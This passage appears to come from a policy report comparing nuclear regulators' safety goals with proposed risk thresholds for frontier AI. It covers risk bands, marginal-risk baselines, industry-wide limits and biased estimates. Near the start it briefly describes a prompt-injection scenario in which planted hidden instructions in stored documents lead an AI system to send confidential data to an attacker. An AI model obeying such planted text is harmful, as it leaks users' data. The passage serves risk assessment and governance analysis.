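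The assessor then traces a path from the hazard to the harm. In one example, an attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions among the outside documents an AI system stores for reference. The system later retrieves the document while answering a routine question and forwards confidential data to the attacker. Assessors can also start from a harm and work backwards to what would make it possible, as nuclear analysts do.

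The arithmetic resembles that for the plant that lost its grid connection. Say there is a 50 percent chance that a system has some dangerous ability, a 4 percent chance that somebody misuses it if so, and a 10 percent chance that the misuse kills 100,000 people. The scenario has a probability of

0.5 × 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.002.

Wisakanto and colleagues accept rougher estimates. They sort likelihoods into nine bands, most of them covering a factor of ten, and severities into six, from one death to more than 500 million. This scenario falls in the likelihood band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 and the severity band that starts at 40,000 deaths. A lookup table converts the pair into a risk level of 6 on a scale from 0 to 9.

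Bands avoid claiming more precision than poor data can support, but they are wide. The severity band in this example runs up to 3.5 million deaths, so the average toll for a scenario in that cell could be anything from 40 to 35,000. That is good enough for deciding which scenarios to worry about first, but far too coarse for checking a system against a limit like the NRC's.

The results go into a report card, which gives a risk level for each part of the list and for six kinds of damage to society, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. A separate log records the reasoning. The method combines scenarios differently from nuclear practice, which matters for any comparison with the safety goals. A nuclear analyst adds up the frequencies of all accident sequences, because the health objectives limit the total. The report card shows the highest level among the scenarios, so ten scenarios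 at level 6 still produce a 6. Wisakanto and colleagues chose the maximum so that averaging would not hide the worst scenario, but adding would not hide it either. Where team members still disagree after discussion, the card also uses the highest estimate, whereas the NRC uses the mean.

AI governance writers take the tradition of the 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* from the nuclear industry. They leave it to whoever uses the results to decide how much risk is acceptable.

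### Who sets the limit

*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a report by Behrens and Özcan for the International Center for Future Generations, compares AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In all four industries, they found, public authorities define acceptable risk, companies must show that they meet the definition, and inspectors keep checking after a product is on the market or a plant is running. AI companies mostly define acceptable risk for themselves and choose their own tests, which Behrens and Özcan call an inversion of good practice elsewhere.

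Their account of the NRC is less reliable. They say it requires operators to show a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and a large release frequency below 1 in a million, and they link to the 1983 trial version of the safety goals. The first figure is only a benchmark, and the NRC dropped the second in 1993. Their broader contrast still holds, but because US nuclear plants answer to a regulator that issues licences, writes detailed engineering rules and sends inspectors, rather than because of numerical limits. A country that gave AI developers only a numerical limit would be copying the part of the system that the NRC relies on least.

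Behrens and Özcan mention only one part of the NRC's standard for acceptable risk, the comparison with other ways of generating electricity, and not the 0.1 percent limits. For AI, they want decision-makers to set the acceptable level by building a consensus, preferably international.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. This promise is the nearest thing to a shared goal so far. The table compares it and the proposals above with the NRC's four levels. The comparison is this report's own.

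| NRC level | Nearest AI counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety goals: no significant added risk | The Seoul promise on intolerable risks | Companies made the promise, and each decides what it means |
| 2. Health objectives: 0.1 percent of existing risk | A risk threshold or risk tolerance | Campos and colleagues give figures only as illustrations |
| 3. Large release: 1 in a million per reactor-year | A limit on an event that comes before the harm, such as terrorists acquiring a biological weapon | The event itself is clearer than "large release", but its limit is still open |
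| 4. Core damage: 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | A capability threshold | It describes an ability and contains no frequency |

Koessler and colleagues point out that the chance of the kind of event in the third row is usually easier to estimate than the chance of the final harm, but that it is harder to decide how high a chance to accept. The NRC's large release guideline failed because of that problem.

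The last row is the weakest match. Core damage is a rare accident, so regulators can ask how often it happens, whereas an AI model that has a dangerous ability has it all the time, often as part of a useful one. The ability is closer to the radioactive material in the reactor than to an accident. A real equivalent of core damage frequency would have to measure how often somebody misuses the ability or the model itself goes wrong.

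### One capability threshold put to the NRC's tests

In October 2024 the AI developer Anthropic set a threshold at the point where a model could "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific or technical education in acquiring, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This threshold meets some, but not all, of the tests that the NRC's commissioners gave their staff for a subsidiary objective.

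The threshold does well on the practical criteria. Testing whether a model helps a science graduate is much simpler than estimating deaths from an attack, and it fits how developers already assess their models. The wording applies to a model of any size or design, and the public can see its purpose, though people could disagree about what "significantly" means.

A lower-level objective must be consistent with the level above, but Anthropic's threshold has no figure above it to be checked against. Acting when the threshold is reached might keep the yearly risk of a mass-casualty attack to 1 in 100 or to 1 in a million, and nobody can tell which from the threshold. For the same reason, nobody can say whether the threshold is so strict that it amounts to a new policy, or whether it achieves the safety the company is aiming for.

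Because of this gap, Anthropic and OpenAI planned different responses to similar model abilities. According to Behrens and Özcan, Anthropic would have halted both development and deployment of a model that reached this threshold until the required safeguards were in place. OpenAI's framework of the time described a similar ability but would have halted only deployment. With an agreed limit on risk, a regulator could at least ask which of these responses met it.

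### Practice in 2026

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, April 2026) found that companies still most often define acceptable risk by capability thresholds rather than by a stated likelihood and severity of harm. Some frameworks, including those of Meta and OpenAI, connect the thresholds to general scenarios of harm, but Ziosi and colleagues say that this mostly establishes that the harm is possible. Campos and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that no developer explicitly set a risk tolerance of the kind they recommend. Many companies also judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to a baseline. The baseline varies by company and may be what human experts can do, the company's own previous model or a competitor's model.

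The law has not supplied the missing figure. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed the main frameworks in September and reported on a workshop of 22 experts. They found that the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the Seoul commitments all call for developers to assess severe risks but largely leave the method open. The EU's Code of Practice, which spells out how developers can comply with the Act, is more specific. It calls on signatories to model and estimate systemic risks using "state of the art" methods, but it does not define these methods, and Jackson and colleagues report that experts have not agreed on what they are.

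They compare two candidate methods. In one, analysts build scenarios and estimate the likelihood and severity of each. In the other, they derive risk thresholds from a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. A network can represent a cyberattack whose later stages are possible only if the earlier ones succeed, and analysts can update it as test results come in. But it needs many probabilities, and experts find it hard to estimate them well.

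Jackson and colleagues say they draw particular inspiration from the *Reactor Safety Study*. The NRC had that study's method for 11 years before it settled on its safety goals, but AI developers in Europe must assess systemic risk with no agreed method or goal.

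## Which parts of the nuclear model work for frontier AI

None of the AI proposals uses the NRC's 0.1 percent ratio, but applying it to AI quickly shows how much of the nuclear model depends on facts about power plants.

### The prompt-death limit applied to everyone

The calculation here is an illustration, not anybody's proposal. The limit on prompt deaths comes to 5 in 10 million a year for an average person within a mile of a plant. An AI system has no such neighbourhood. Koessler and colleagues think that a risk threshold for AI may have to cover the whole world, because companies offer their models globally and a cyberattack can reach any computer on the internet. If each of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive may bear the same risk as a plant's neighbours, the limit allows

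8,200,000,000 × 0.0000005 = 4,100

expected deaths a year. Around the invented plant with 1,000 people within a mile, it allowed one death every 2,000 years.

The 4,100 is an average. AI could produce that average by contributing to 4,100 separate deaths every year, or by killing nobody in almost any year but carrying a one-in-two-million chance each year of killing everyone. Each person's annual risk is 5 in 10 million in both cases, so both just meet the limit. Societies could study deaths that occur every year and reduce them, but killing everyone would leave nobody to learn from it and no later generations. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for regulating AI through risk budgets, also fails to distinguish the two cases, because it defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm.

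Commissioner Bernthal raised a local version of this problem in his separate views on the 1986 statement. The health objectives do not depend on how many people live near a plant, so he argued that a reactor in New York's Central Park could meet them. With 100,000 people within a mile instead of 1,000, a plant at the limit would cause 100 times as many expected deaths and still pass. This mattered less for reactors because the NRC separately favoured sites in less populated areas, but AI developers cannot reduce the number of people at risk by choosing a remote site.

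Other proposals of the time did limit the total. The Atomic Industrial Forum suggested at most 0.1 deaths a year for each 1,000 megawatts of generating capacity. According to the NRC history, the agency's advisory committee went further in 1980 and gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, using a coefficient of 1.2 for early deaths. If the coefficient is applied as an exponent, an accident that kills N people counts as N^1.2 deaths. One accident that kills 1,000 people then counts as about 4,000 deaths, while 1,000 accidents that kill one person each still count as 1,000.

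For AI catastrophes, the weight given to large accidents matters far more than the ratio that Bernthal called arbitrary. Changing that ratio from 0.1 to 0.2 percent only doubles the allowed risk. In the AI illustration, a one-in-two-million annual chance of killing 8.2 billion people would count as roughly 390,000 equivalent deaths a year. To bring that down to 4,100, the chance would have to fall to about 1 in 190 million. Under the Dutch rule, the acceptable frequency falls with the square of the number of deaths. Applied at this scale, it would allow a chance of about 1.5 in 10²³ a year, which no analysis could verify.

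Existing practice offers little help in choosing that weight. Koessler and colleagues found that many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to 1 in a million a year. But for an accident that kills 1,000 people, the limits in the survey they cite range from 1 in a million a year to 1 in 100 billion.

### Several developers, one public

Most reactors have different neighbours, so if ten plants at distant sites each sit exactly at the limit, a person living near one of them still bears only about 0.1 percent of added risk of accidental death. The exception is a site with several reactors. Because AI developers all expose the same people, ten developers at 0.1 percent each would add 1 percent to everyone's risk of accidental death, and the 4,100 expected deaths in the illustration would become 41,000. Ten is a realistic number, since *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams,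 Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) counted 13 organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025.

The obvious fix is to set one limit for the whole industry and divide it. Regulators have taken similar approaches. In 1985 the NRC's advisory committee supported the principle that no single major issue or accident should account for more than about 10 percent of an objective. American rules for rocket launches once set separate limits for flying debris, toxic releases and blast, each 30 in a million. In 2016 the regulator replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which left the total about the same.

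Dividing a limit among competing companies is harder than dividing it among hazards. If ten developers hold equal shares, an eleventh can enter only if the others give up part of theirs. Equal shares would also treat a company with a billion users like one with a few thousand. *CENTRY* avoids this difficulty because it divides its budget among the components of a single AI system, and the budget Campos and colleagues describe also belongs to one developer. Someone would still need to add up the budgets across developers.

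### Malicious users

The safety goals cover accidents and normal operation, but they leave out sabotage and the theft of nuclear material. The commissioners saw "no basis" for measuring those risks and meant to keep them very low by other means. This exclusion leaves out some unusual events at a power plant, but for frontier AI it would leave out a large part of the risk, including criminals using a model to break into computers and terrorists using one to make a weapon.

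One objection to risk thresholds is that developers should not have to answer for harm done with their models. A general-purpose model, like electricity, has more uses than its maker could foresee or control. Koessler and colleagues reply that tort and criminal law already deal with this problem, because causing a harm is not enough to make someone liable. A regulator could count harm that comes directly from a model's use, including malicious use, and exclude indirect effects such as lost jobs. They think a limit on developers is easiest to justify when a single event could do great damage and there is no downstream company to hold responsible. This is a good answer to which harms should count, but a regulator would still have to measure them.

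Newer threat models try to estimate AI risk numerically. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), by Murray, Barrett and colleagues, sets out the general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), by many of the same researchers, applies it to hacking. The second paper defines each scenario by its attacker, target and method, such as a criminal group that breaks into a small company through a flaw in its public website and demands a ransom. It uses past incidents and expert advice to estimate the risk without useful help from AI. It then estimates how much AI adds to that risk by changing the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one makes, the chance of success at each step and the damage done.

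Some invented numbers show how these factors combine. Suppose that 100 groups each attempt five attacks a year, 2 percent succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 120, the attempts to eight and the success rate to 3 percent, the damage becomes

120 × 8 × 0.03 × $1 million = $28.8 million.

No single change is dramatic, but together they nearly triple the damage.

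For ordinary cybercrime, this is a fair answer to the commissioners' complaint, because there are many past attacks to learn from. It is much weaker for the harms that matter most. According to Jackson and colleagues, biological weapons and loss of control over AI have no equivalent to the standard catalogue of attackers' steps that exists for hacking. Loss of control also has no past rate to start from. Even for hacking, the rate of attacks without AI will become harder to observe as criminals start to use AI routinely.

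Unlike pumps, attackers also react to defences. If a developer blocks one route to a weapon, an analyst can lower the risk estimate for that route, but some of the people who would have used it will try another. Jackson and colleagues point out that most current risk models describe a fixed attack on a fixed defence. Most also assume that the steps in an attack are independent, although an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Assuming independence causes the same kind of error in reactor assessments, because a flood can disable both the grid and the backup generators.

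### Estimating the risk

Unlike a reactor, a neural network has no separate parts with known failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues write that fine-tuning or a new release can also change how a system behaves, and that an advanced system may fail in ways nobody had listed. They compare the problem to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

The September 2026 workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues describes what else is missing. Nobody can set bounds on the ways a general-purpose system might fail. Analysts cannot check their forecasts against outcomes because the catastrophes they want to predict have not happened, and near misses are poorly documented. Analysts can also model only a small selection of scenarios, so many estimates may in effect be lower bounds.

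A lower bound on risk can show that a system exceeds a limit, but not that it stays within it. If the combined risk from three scenarios is above the limit, the total risk must be too, but if it is below, the scenarios left out could still bring the total above the limit.

Reactor assessments are incomplete too, but operating experience provides some check on them. A fleet of 100 reactors, each at the benchmark of one core damage accident in 10,000 years, would have one such accident a century on average. If the true rate were ten times higher, there would be one a decade, and regulators would notice. Experience can't provide the same check on estimates of the risk of a global AI catastrophe, because the first one would do the harm that the estimates were meant to help prevent.

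Defenders of risk thresholds can reply that the NRC adopted its goals without waiting for good estimates. In 1980 its advisory committee expected large uncertainties and significant differences between independent estimates of the same risk. In 1987 the committee conceded that analysts had a "fundamental inability" to calculate risk precisely. It still thought NRC staff and the industry would make more balanced and consistent decisions with the goals and risk assessments than without them.

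That reply works well for setting priorities. Two AI risk models might give very different estimates of the yearly damage from cyberattacks but the same result for which safeguard would reduce it most, and Jackson and colleagues treat such agreement as useful evidence. In 1985, the advisory committee likewise found reactor assessments very valuable for deciding which safety problems to work on first.

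The nuclear model is a weak argument for relying on a numerical risk limit. The NRC could tolerate poor risk estimates because its safety goals supplemented detailed engineering rules, and the committee told the staff to build enough margin into those rules to allow for errors in the analysis. A regulator who used a risk limit in place of such rules would have no safeguard against those errors.

### Pressure on the estimates

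A limit also gives companies a reason to produce estimates that fall below it. Koessler and colleagues list this among the main objections to risk thresholds, since a company can use the subjectivity of the process to get the answer it wants and give it "an added veneer of plausibility". But if the threshold is fixed beforehand, a company cannot look at its estimate and then decide that this much risk is acceptable. It can still bias the estimate, though outsiders can at least look for that bias.

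Owners of nuclear plants have a financial reason to prevent serious accidents, because they would lose the plant. Chauncey Starr argued in 1981 that protecting this investment may often require more safety than the public would demand. He wanted the NRC to set design criteria for measures that protect the public but not the plant, such as the containment building. Safeguards against AI misuse are mostly of this kind. A company whose model helps somebody attack a hospital may face lawsuits and a damaged reputation, but it still has a working model to sell. Self-interest is therefore likely to improve AI safety less than it improved reactor safety, so AI needs stronger outside checks.

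Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators verify companies' estimates or require more assessors, including outsiders. A company could also ask different people to estimate the separate steps of a biological attack, from the idea to the release, so that nobody can aim for a particular overall probability. This makes the result harder to manipulate deliberately, but small biases still compound when the estimates are multiplied. If five assessors each lower their estimate by 20 percent, the overall probability falls by about two-thirds.

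Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe wanted stricter independence for evaluators, so that no organisation would both audit a developer and sell it services. They also suggested safe harbours, which would protect a company from legal consequences if it reported a danger before it had a remedy. Independence alone does not ensure a good risk estimate, which needs information from both companies and governments. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence about who might want to cause a catastrophe.

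### Compared with what?

The NRC's second safety goal compares nuclear power with other ways of generating electricity. Coal was a natural choice because it also produced electricity and people could count the deaths it caused. Frontier AI has no such alternative, and companies have mostly compared their models with existing AI.

Considering marginal risk makes sense because withdrawing a new model would prevent little harm if it offers only what people can already get cheaply elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) relies on this argument for models that anyone can download, although it says that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what is already available. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, provided that analysts state the increase in absolute terms. The absolute figure matters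 because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

The dispute is over the baseline. Williams and colleagues found that the frameworks of at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk from competitors' models. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival had released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but only if doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic similarly reasoned that the extra risk would be small.

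Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can establish this. A company would have to judge a rival's model and safeguards from outside, though it already struggles to judge its own. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of users, so a second careless company adds to them. Malicious users may also combine two models to do what neither could do alone. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aircraft manufacturer persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

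Judging developers by marginal risk makes each one look safer when the others are more reckless. In a LessWrong discussion of the post *marginal risk is bs*, one participant reasoned that, with three to ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total. Another asked what would happen if three developers each had an independent 80 percent chance. If that means the chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 99.2 percent, and removing one developer lowers it only to 96 percent. Each company could truthfully say that it added just 3.2 percentage points.

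The baseline can also drift. Suppose a rule lets each new model add 10 percent to the risk from the models already available. After 24 releases, the risk could be almost ten times what it was, although each release met the rule. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this exponential growth. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces the problem to "post-AI" baselines, which include existing models, and finds that developers do not consistently say whether they use one. The alternative is a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023.

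The NRC's health objectives compare the risk from a plant with the risk from "other accidents" and of cancer from "all other causes", so a more dangerous nuclear industry would not loosen its own limit. The equivalent for AI is a pre-AI baseline. The NRC also considers marginal risk when an owner wants to change a plant, but it normally accepts more than a very small increase only if the plant's total risk is below a fixed limit. An AI regulator could also combine a marginal risk test with a limit on total risk, using different numbers. The main difficulty is that as the pre-AI period becomes more distant, estimates of what people could do without AI will rely increasingly on old data or on experiments with volunteers.

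### Who may set the level

Deciding how much risk to accept means deciding what a life is worth, how much future generations count and how cautious to be when estimates are poor. Critics of risk thresholds say that people will never agree on these questions. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already answer them, without saying so, whenever they release a model. They would let companies experiment with thresholds now, but consider regulators the most legitimate people to set them.

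The NRC's experience supports having a public body set risk thresholds for frontier AI. Its advisory committee, though made up of technical experts, treated the choice of safety criteria as a mainly social and political task. The 1981 workshops included public interest groups and universities as well as the industry. For AI, Ziosi and colleagues report proposals to consult the public, for instance through panels that represent different groups.

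Such a body would still need a way to choose a number. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied theirs from other industries or countries. Maritime regulators are a rare exception. They used company revenue to estimate aviation's benefit per death, then applied the same ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefit because it may miss much of the value of a scientific discovery.

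The NRC acted under a law passed by Congress, and its limits protect people who live near American plants. No regulator has similar authority to protect everyone an AI model could harm, so even a well-chosen threshold would have limited reach. A national regulator could limit the total risk to its own residents, but they would also be exposed to models that companies release abroad. It would have to hold domestic developers to a stricter limit to leave room for the risk from developers it cannot control.
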